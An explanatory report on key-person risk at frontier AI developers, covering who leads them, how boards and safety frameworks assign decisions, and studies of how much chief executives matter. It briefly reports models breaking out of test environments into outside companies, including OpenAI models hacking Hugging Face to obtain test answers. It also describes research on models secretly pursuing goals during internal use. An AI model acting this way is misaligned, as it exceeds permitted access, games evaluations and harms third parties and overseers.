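# Key-person risk and the vetting of leaders at frontier AI developers

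## Who leads the frontier AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful exist, and at each of them a few people have a large say in what the company builds, how carefully it tests its models and when it releases them to the public. This creates key-person risk, the risk to an organisation, or to people outside it, when much depends on one person's presence, judgement or integrity. Banks, nuclear operators and airlines have faced versions of this risk for decades, and regulators often respond by vetting people before they take senior posts. The AI developers are much younger companies, and founders still run most of them.

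An AI model gets most of its abilities from training, in which engineers feed it huge amounts of text and other data, and chips adjust billions of internal numbers, known as weights, until the model performs well. Doing this at the frontier takes rare skill and a lot of money. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary from around the start of 2025, put the cost of training one model at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, with clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to manage. These costs keep the number of frontier developers small. The group has no clear boundary, however, and a longer list than the one below would include several more Chinese firms and perhaps a European one.

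### The companies and the people in charge

| Developer | Who runs it in December 2026 | Did that person found it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Yes, with others |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Yes, one of seven founders |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president, who reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet | No, in either case |
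| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive, with Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer | Zuckerberg yes, Wang no |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Yes |

Altman has led OpenAI for years, apart from four days in November 2023 after the board dismissed him. Moore's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) still listed him as chief executive on 1 December 2026. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, lead the company. Daniela is its president and chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its disclosure to investors before it sold shares to the public that November.

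Google recently became the exception among the six. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, ran the unit as its chief executive until August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he then became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Kavukcuoglu did not get the chief executive's title. On paper at least, the most senior person with day-to-day authority over Gemini is now Pichai, a professional manager who is also responsible for a search engine, a phone business and much else.

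Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does its AI work in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) traces the division to one phone call between Zuckerberg and Wang, who was 29 when the article appeared.

Musk's developer began as xAI, and many people still call it that. It merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, but the change had no date yet (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). The merger matters more than the name because the developer is now part of a much larger company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Lazarus (2026), in *Meet the SpaceX insiders Elon Musk trusts*, described an inner circle of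 executives whom Musk relies on to run that company.

Liang launched DeepSeek, the only Chinese company in the table, in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. By late 2026 it also had outside investors. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) listed the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the backers of a $15 billion funding round. Liang led the round himself and stayed in control of the company, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

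### Who does what inside a company

Shareholders own a company but leave others to run it. They vote on a few matters, chiefly who sits on the board and whether to merge or sell the business. Each share usually carries one vote, though some companies issue special classes of shares that give founders more votes than their stake alone would.

The board of directors stands between the shareholders and the managers. Directors meet several times a year, approve the largest plans, and hire, set the pay of and if necessary dismiss the chief executive. They learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they supervise, a long-standing weakness of boards. The chief executive runs the company day to day, picks the other senior managers, divides the budget and makes any decisions the board has not reserved for itself, usually a wide range.

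Some directors are also managers of the company, and a board made up only of such people would be supervising itself. This is why boards have independent directors, who have no job at the company and no material tie to its managers. Directors should find it easier to vote against a chief executive when their salaries do not depend on that person's goodwill, but the record is mixed on whether independent directors do so.

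Two of the six developers have added to this standard arrangement. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. To address this, it let a trust choose most of its directors. The trust's five seats are for people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's founders keep just over half of the votes on most other matters.

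A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business because it can choose the business's directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its own directors must use its money and powers for its stated mission. *Built to benefit everyone* says that the nonprofit dates from 2015 and the business from 2019, and that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the foundation owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors, under an understanding with California's attorney general. The size of someone's stake is therefore a poor guide to their power at these companies. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they are partly supervising themselves.

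*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three promise to benefit humanity, though the developers have quite different legal forms. Anthropic's promise is in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the company, while OpenAI's is in a charter of principles. Google DeepMind's is on the "About" page of its website, and its owner, Alphabet, is an ordinary company with the usual duties to shareholders.

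### The decisions that matter for safety

A safety-relevant decision changes the chance or size of serious harm from a model. Most of a chief executive's daily work doesn't involve such decisions. They fall into a few main kinds and arise at different points in a model's life.

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run, and at what scale. This depends largely on money, which can be spent before anyone knows what it will buy. In *Muse Wonder*, on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion before he and his colleagues had seen the models. That money was for computing capacity rather than a single run, but the capacity determines how large later runs can be, and a company that has paid for it is under pressure to use it.

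A company can use a new model internally long before it releases the model to customers. A manager might, for example, let the model rewrite the company's own software, with access to systems that outsiders cannot reach. People outside the company may not know about this use, so it draws far less attention than a release.

The decision people usually have in mind is whether to release a model. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group of advisers assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. These steps come from OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off after release. A release is harder to undo when the company publishes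 the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, because it cannot get them back.

Security spending is an important leadership decision because a thief who copies the weights has the model without the safeguards that the developer runs around it. If a security chief asks for money to guard the weights against a foreign intelligence service, and a research chief wants the same money for chips, someone has to decide which request to fund.

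The last kind of decision is how to respond to a warning. For example, an engineer reports that a model behaved strangely in a test, and a manager must decide whether to stop the work or continue and investigate later. These decisions are often small and quick, and may leave little trace. Someone who never formally approves a release can still cause or prevent a lot of harm by how they treat people who bring bad news.

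### Why outsiders care who decides

A dangerous model can hurt people who never chose to deal with its developer, whereas the losses from an ordinary bad business decision fall mostly on shareholders, staff and customers, who had some choice. Between July and September 2026, developers disclosed a series of cases in which models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing.

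Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argued that the public knew of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. They are campaigning for the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would license outside bodies to check developers' safety work, and their claim goes a little too far. They report that Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, so that case might well have come out anyway. The claim looks right for the Anthropic cases. Nobody had detected those break-ins at the time, and they came to light because people at the company decided to search the records and publish what they found, which other people in the same jobs might not have done.

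Few rules govern whether an AI developer may train or release a particular model, so the decision depends largely on the judgement of whoever is in charge. Developers do have some legal duties, in the European Union for instance. In the United States, according to an October 2026 headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page, the industry was signing on to a safety pact with President Trump, but the pact was voluntary. In contrast, aircraft makers do not have the only say on whether a new plane is fit to fly, as Freedman and Hadfield point out, and drug companies do not approve their own medicines.

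The person in charge may not be the one to watch, though. The Brookings commentary argued that researchers hold more of the power, because so few people can build a frontier model and a developer that loses them may not survive. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, the staff's threat to leave helped bring him back. The argument has some merit, but the same commentary allowed that no single employee may be able to stop a release, and that the leaders control the budgets. Those budgets have grown a great deal since, and leaders, unlike researchers, can make $100 billion commitments.

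The first question is how much depends on the individuals who lead frontier developers, and how much would happen anyway under someone else. The second is who can check those leaders once they are in office, and whether boards, trustees and nonprofits that look powerful on paper can use their powers against a determined chief executive. These checks also depend on individuals. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first trustees. In many countries, would-be bank directors must satisfy a regulator that they are honest and competent before they start. The third question is who, if anyone, requires the same of the people who run frontier developers, and whether such vetting would predict how they behave.

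## What key-person risk is and how much individual leaders matter

In ordinary business use, key-person risk is the risk that a company will suffer if a particular person dies or leaves, and companies can buy insurance against it. At a frontier developer, relying on one person is also risky while that person remains in charge. A chief executive could stay for twenty years and make reckless decisions, or could secretly answer to a blackmailer.

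### Dependence, discretion and compromise

Dependence is the risk that a key person dies, falls ill, resigns or is dismissed, and the organisation cannot manage without them. Discretion is the risk that the person makes bad or selfish decisions and nobody else can stop them. Compromise is the risk that someone else gains leverage over the person, perhaps through a bribe, a debt or a threat to their family, and uses it to steal the company's technology or steer its decisions.

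A remedy for one of these risks can make another worse. A developer that fears losing its founder might give the founder enough votes to block any dismissal. That reduces the risk from dependence, but it also means no one can remove the founder if the founder's judgement fails. A board that wants to limit discretion might let a dozen more people see the founder's plans and the test results behind them, so that they can object, but a foreign intelligence service could then bribe or threaten any of those people. The usual defence against compromise is to keep secrets among a few trusted people, which leaves fewer people able to take over if one of them dies.

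Protecting founders from dismissal seems to hurt startups' performance. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) studied startups with venture capital funding. Those that replaced a founder did worse than those that didn't, but this may be because struggling startups are more likely to replace their founders. Ewens and Marx therefore looked at changes that 14 American states made to their laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from leaving for a rival. These changes affected how many outside executives a startup could hire, for reasons unrelated to how well it was doing. Using them to estimate the effect of replacing a founder, the researchers found that it appeared to improve performance.

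Key-person risk concerns how much individual leaders matter, while the concentration of power among companies concerns how few companies control frontier AI. If two developers merged and a committee ran the result, power would be more concentrated but no individual would matter more than before. If a regulator split a developer in two and the same founder controlled both halves, there would be more companies but just as much key-person risk. The two problems still affect each other. A cautious chief executive who delays a release may achieve little if five rivals go ahead, while a reckless one can do harm alone, because the rivals' caution does not make a dangerous model safer.

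### How an event study works

How much a leader matters is hard to measure because companies do not change leaders at random. Boards tend to dismiss chief executives when the company is doing badly, and it may then recover whoever takes over. Economists have therefore studied leaders who died in office, since no board chose the date. Many use event studies, which compare a share price's movement after some news with the movement expected without it.

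Here is an example with invented numbers. A company has 100 million shares at $100 each, so it is worth $10 billion. Its chief executive dies in a car crash, and on the day the news comes out the stock market as a whole rises by 1%. The simplest guess is that the company's shares would have done the same, so the expected return is 1% and the expected price is $101. The shares actually close at $96, a return of −4%. The abnormal return is the difference between the two:

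−4% − 1% = −5%

For a company worth $10 billion, that is $500 million, meaning investors collectively thought the company was worth about that much less with its next leader than with the one who died. The figure includes any cost of the handover and any change in the chief executive's pay. Because it compares the dead leader with a likely successor, it would be close to zero for an excellent leader with an equally good deputy.

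One company's result also proves very little. Share prices move by several per cent for many reasons, so a 5% fall might have had nothing to do with the crash. If the chief executive had been ill for months, the share price might have fallen long before the death, and the event study would miss most of the effect. Researchers therefore study many deaths together and prefer sudden ones.

### What investors do when a chief executive dies

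The method goes back at least to *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985), which covered 53 sudden deaths of senior executives. Share prices hardly moved on average, but returns varied more than usual, which suggests that some deaths lowered share prices and others raised them.

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) confirmed this with a much larger sample of 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After the sudden deaths, the average abnormal return over four days was −1.02%, too small to distinguish from chance. But a tenth of the companies fell by at least 13%, and another tenth rose by at least 11%. In an ordinary four-day period, the equivalent figures were about 6% in each direction.

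The rises are surprising because, if every company had the best leader it could get at a fair price, a leader's death could not leave shareholders better off. Age accounts for some of the pattern, especially among founders. Shares fell by 5.92% on average when a founder under 59 died, but rose by 7.04% when a founder over 65 died. Jenter and colleagues suggest that many older founders are entrenched, or hard to remove, so they stay on after shareholders would prefer someone else. In the terms used above, investors were worried about dependence on the younger founders and had been putting up with the older founders' discretion. The same founder could well pose both problems at different ages.

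Applying these averages to any one person would be a mistake. Some of the groups are tiny, and age, length of service, company size and the other characteristics together accounted for less than 35% of the variation in returns.

Frontier developers also fit the pattern only in part. The five founders who run them are all under 59. Anthropic and SpaceX first sold shares to the public in 2026, and in the study, companies that had listed within the previous six years lost 4.0% on average. But the developers' size suggests a smaller loss, since the smallest third of companies lost 6.7% while the largest third showed no clear loss. The median company among all 449 had $92 million in assets, so most of this evidence comes from firms much smaller than OpenAI or Meta.

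Jenter and colleagues tested whether investors were right about which leaders mattered by looking at which companies failed over the next three years, through bankruptcy, liquidation or removal from the stock exchange. The third with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies that had not lost a leader, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Investors evidently had some idea of who mattered. They also seemed to know when a sick leader had stayed too long. At 80 companies whose chief executive's illness was public knowledge, the shares gained 2.05% on average on news that the person was leaving.

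Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs*, found that market reactions to unexpected CEO deaths grew steadily between 1950 and 2009. This may be because leaders came to matter more over that period, or only because investors believed they did.

### Founders of young companies, and leaders in hospital

The largest effects come from startups. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) examines the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs. According to CMA Australia's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study used tax records of 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015 and counted anyone who held at least 10% of a firm at its founding as an entrepreneur. A death cut sales by about 60% on average at the larger startups, while the main effect at smaller ones was closure.

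*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), an earlier version of the work, covered 205 firms whose majority owner had died. Becker and Hvide matched each with a similar firm, founded in the same year, whose owner was still alive, and tracked how their performance diverged. The death reduced survival by about 25% and doubled the chance of bankruptcy. The affected firms showed no sign of recovery even four or five years later. Becker and Hvide had expected them to recover after an initial dip, as they would if the only problem were the disruption of a sudden change in leadership. The death of a founder who ran the firm also did far more damage than the death of a hired chief executive, so the founders seem to have been hard to replace.

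These were very small firms. In the 2015 version, firms with five to eight employees were larger than most, and Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth. The effect was weaker in firms more than seven years old, although the later version still found serious setbacks in firms older than eight. Anthropic has thousands of employees and is several years old. A closer parallel might be a new laboratory in its first year or two, before it has built up a staff and a way of working.

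Startups also depend on people other than the founder. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) looked at American startups in which an employee died young. Revenue and employment suffered for at least ten years if the employee had joined in the startup's first year, but the damage was small and temporary if the employee had joined later. This gives some support to the Brookings commentary's view that key researchers matter as well as leaders, at least those who joined at the start.

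A chief executive's stay in hospital can show what a company loses when its leader isn't working, because the same person usually returns, whereas a death also changes who leads the company. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) found that profitability and investment changed significantly when the chief executive was in hospital. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing firms, in family-controlled firms and in industries that rely heavily on skilled people. Stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

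Bennedsen and colleagues studied 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. The firms were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD, where Bennedsen taught. Becker and Hvide, citing an earlier version of the study, report that when a chief executive spent more than 30 days of a year in hospital, the firm's return on assets (its yearly profit as a share of what it owns) fell by about one percentage point. That loss is noticeable but survivable, since a firm that normally made $8 on every $100 of assets would still make about $7.

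### Do managers have a style of their own?

Profit reflects a leader's decisions only indirectly. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, studied those decisions more directly by following about 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. If a manager tends to buy other businesses, for instance, both employers should buy more businesses than usual while that manager is there. Bertrand and Schoar first built a statistical model that used the company, the year and measures such as size, then checked how much adding the managers' identities improved its fit to the data.

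The answer varied a great deal with the kind of decision. The share of variation that the model accounted for rose from 25% to 36% for the number of businesses a company bought, from 46% to 83% for overheads as a share of sales, and only from 39% to 41% for the company's reliance on borrowing. Much of the improvement for acquisitions came from heads of divisions and chief operating officers rather than chief executives.

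These results are more directly relevant to safety than the share-price studies are. Safety teams and security budgets are overhead costs, and releasing a model, like making an acquisition, is a large, occasional decision that depends on judgement. It is reasonable to expect such decisions to vary with the person making them, though Bertrand and Schoar did not study safety spending or model releases.

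They also cautioned that they had not measured cause and effect. A board that has already decided to expand may hire a manager known for buying companies. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) tested this by separating departures that boards chose from those they did not, such as deaths and health problems. Company policies changed by an unusual amount only after departures that boards chose, and the changes were larger when a company had more candidates to pick from. Fee and colleagues concluded that managers may well have styles, but that boards know about them and choose accordingly. *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and found no significant unusual change in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after departures that boards did not choose.

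This is the strongest evidence that individuals matter less than people think. Jenter and colleagues agree that the average effect on performance is zero but say that gains and losses cancel out. They found that profit margins moved more than usual in both directions after sudden deaths. Fee and colleagues looked for such extra variation and did not find it, which may be because they grouped sudden deaths with deaths after an illness. Jenter and colleagues saw no unusual swings in performance after the slower deaths, perhaps because a company copes better when it has months to prepare.

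Neither result is strong evidence about founders who have run a company from the start. Bertrand and Schoar could only study managers who changed employers, which leaves out someone like Zuckerberg. Fee and colleagues believe boards pick leaders for their style, but that doesn't apply to founders because nobody chose them for the job.

### How much of the difference is luck?

Management researchers study more directly how much chief executives matter. They take years of profit figures from many companies and estimate how much of the variation is associated with the year, the industry, the company and finally the chief executive. The chief executive's share is often around 15%.

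Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that much of the measured CEO effect is luck. If dice decided a company's profit each year and every chief executive served for three years, some would roll high all three times and others low, and the method would attribute the difference to their ability. To measure this error, Fitza reran the calculation with random numbers in place of the real profits. This produced a "CEO effect" of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be separated from chance.

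Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise and got similar figures. They noted that adding thousands of chief executives to a model always improves its fit a little, even when they have no effect, and that a standard correction exists for this. They also tried a multilevel model, which is designed for data where yearly results are grouped by chief executive, chief executives by company, and companies by industry.

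| Calculation | Effect in real profits | Effect in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with the standard correction | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The correction accounts for chance that varies independently from year to year, but it does less about luck that lasts for several years, which is common in business. A chief executive who takes over just before a five-year boom in the company's main product will look gifted in every row of the table. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, most of the effect is still luck. The two sides have not settled this, so a figure such as 20% is weak evidence on its own. The studies of sudden deaths are a better guide because a fatal car crash is no more likely at the start of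 a boom than at the end.

Whatever the true size of the effect, the chief executive seems to matter more than any other manager. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017, and found that the other managers had important but smaller effects.

### Leaders matter more when nobody can stop them

Countries allow a test that companies do not, because their leaders work under such different rules. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) compared economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. Growth changed by more than it usually did in those countries. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six, adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over a decade, that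 would make an economy around 16% larger.

Jones and Olken found that growth changed after a leader's death in autocracies but not in democracies. Among autocrats, those who faced no legislature or rival parties had the largest effects on growth.

If this carries over to companies, the rules around a chief executive would affect both whether they misbehave and how much their personality matters. The comparison is loose, because engineers at Meta can resign and join a competitor more easily than most citizens can leave a dictatorship, and a company also has to contend with customers and courts. But the startup and share-price evidence also shows the largest effects where one person has few constraints or is hard to remove.

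### Why safety is missing from the evidence

All of these company studies measure money or ordinary business policy, mostly for practical reasons. Stock exchanges publish daily prices and companies publish standardized annual accounts, so researchers can compare thousands of firms over decades. No similar record exists of how carefully companies treated people outside them.

A company's share price can also rise when a change of leader makes a serious accident more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cautious chief executive dies and investors expect the successor to skip three months of testing. Skipping it will earn the company an extra $2 billion but add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage. The company is worth $100 billion, and its shareholders cannot lose more than that, so their expected loss is 1% of $100 billion,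 or $1 billion. This leaves them with a net gain of $1 billion, and the share price rises. The total expected damage is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, most of which would fall on other people. An event study would correctly find that the dead leader had been bad for shareholders, but it would not count the expected harm to everyone else.

It is also hard to measure how leaders affect rare events. Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths had no effect on the likelihood of war, but warned that wars are so uncommon that their sample might have been too small to reveal one. Serious AI accidents are rarer still. Even if a leader's character doubled the risk of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 2%, the company would probably go decades without one under either kind of leader.

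There are also too few leaders to compare. The six frontier developers have had very few changes at the top. The best known, Altman's four days out of office in 2023 and Hassabis's move in 2026, were deliberate decisions, so researchers cannot treat them as random events, as they can deaths in car crashes. The share-price studies needed dozens of deaths to find any effect, and the clearest result, that some leaders help and others harm, came only with a sample of 152 deaths.

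## Who decides whether a model is trained, used or released

Developers' own rules set out which decisions the chief executive makes. This makes them a more direct source on how much a chief executive affects safety than statistics about past leaders, which cannot show the size of that effect. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision, as distinct from advising on or reviewing it. A safety framework can involve dozens of people and still give the decision right to only one.

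### From test results to a decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

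According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, Altman or his delegate makes the final decision after receiving advice from the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protection. Stokel-Walker reported that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

This arrangement may change. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), though Stokel-Walker still described the same chain in November. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, still based on the Preparedness Framework, that explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

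Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues and usually some outsiders criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead, and the board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards.

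The one exception is when a major part of the case for going ahead is that the model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The board and the trust must then both approve the report. This is a sensible precaution, because every developer could make that argument at once, each pointing to the others. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people the exception constrains, also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so has a large say in when the exception applies.

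| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Who gathers evidence | The company's own testers | The company's own specialists |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, usually some outsiders |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else has a say | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | The board and the trust must approve if the case leans on other companies' risks |

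Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between its two deciders, the chief executive and the officer. It seems to require both to agree, so either can block a release. But the officer is an employee, and nothing in the policy stops the chief executive from replacing one who refuses too often. The officer's formal power, which is what the rules allow, may therefore be greater than the officer's effective power, which is what the officer can do once others have responded.

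### Twelve frameworks, scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 weighted criteria, starting from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They then gave each company a percentage score on every criterion, with quotations and reasons for each score.

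Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest for governance, which includes who decides and who checks. The median there was 20%, and the best-practice score was 75%. Most developers could therefore improve their governance a great deal by adopting rules that a competitor already has.

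Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning something similar, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff independent of a project check whether the company follows its own rules.

The frameworks left companies a lot of discretion over the largest decisions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Where a framework does not specify who decides, the chief executive presumably decides whatever the board has not reserved for itself, as is usual in companies. That would mean Zuckerberg at Meta, Musk at SpaceXAI and Pichai at Google, who may in practice leave most of these decisions to Kavukcuoglu.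 All three companies may have revised their frameworks since the scoring. DeepSeek was not one of the twelve.

These scores measure written promises, so they can underrate a careful company with a vague document or overrate a careless one with a detailed document. The benchmark also came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author, so the percentages partly measure agreement with SaferAI's view of good practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The low marks on governance are still hard to excuse, because any company can write down who makes the final decision, even if nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI.

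### A borderline result a week before launch

Suppose that a week before a developer plans to launch a model, its evaluation team reports that the model may be able to help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Novices got further with the model than with a search engine in some tests but not in others, so the evaluators want another month.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive can call off a launch, but the evaluators cannot. The companies differ in who can block the chief executive's decision to go ahead.

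At OpenAI, the result goes to the Safety Advisory Group. Much of the argument will probably be about whether the model has reached High capability, because the commitment to have safeguards before deployment applies only if it has. If the group thinks it has and recommends waiting, Altman or his delegate can agree or can launch on Monday anyway. Only the Safety and Security Committee could then stop the launch, and it would have to learn of the dispute and act within days.

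At Anthropic, the specialists' finding goes to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company can launch the model before the next Risk Report, which could be months away, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, so if Amodei wants to launch with the existing safeguards and the officer wants the extra month, the officer should be able to block the launch, at least on paper.

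Then someone points out that a rival's model has been giving the same help since the spring. If this becomes a main reason to go ahead, the board and the trust should each have a veto. But the policy ties their approval to Risk Reports, so it is less clear how the rule would apply to a launch between two reports. An evaluator who still objects can report a breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, but that will not help if the two deciders followed every step and still made a bad decision.

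The dispute might also never reach the chief executive. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. If the head of the evaluation team had attributed Monday's result to noise, Altman or Amodei would have had nothing to decide.

### Use inside the company

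In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected developers to use their most capable systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. A company that automates its own research could keep pulling further ahead of its competitors, and might gain more from that than from selling the model.

They focused on two dangers. The first is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could be put to work on AI research, where it might gain access and resources without anyone noticing. The second is that a company could build up enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before outsiders knew what it had. How bad the second would be depends heavily on who leads the company.

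Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that rules for internal use appeared to be absent. They recommended that each developer set up an oversight board and a technical team to supervise internal use. Stelling and colleagues note that California now requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover it. Anthropic's policy covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones through misaligned behaviour or automated research, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally. But Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after judging that a model poses such risks, so the model could be in use for weeks before the public learns of it.

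The chief executive could also misuse an internal model. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate research restrict or monitor their staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that nobody can get around the rules on internal use. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally. It does plan to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

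People with the authority to stop an activity can use it only if they know the activity is happening. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a UN-mandated panel's account of the break-ins at OpenAI, engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. For about two months, whoever could have stopped the tests had no clear reason to. eWeek reported that OpenAI later paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards.

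### Changing the framework

A leader whose model fails the framework's requirements may be able to change the requirements. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a developer that removes a promise from its framework no longer risks a fine for later breaking it. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The largest change came in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached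 the next level of capability. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when they all have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them.

Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That may well be true, but it is also a convenient argument for any chief executive who does not want to stop, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether this concern or a reluctance to stop was the stronger motive.

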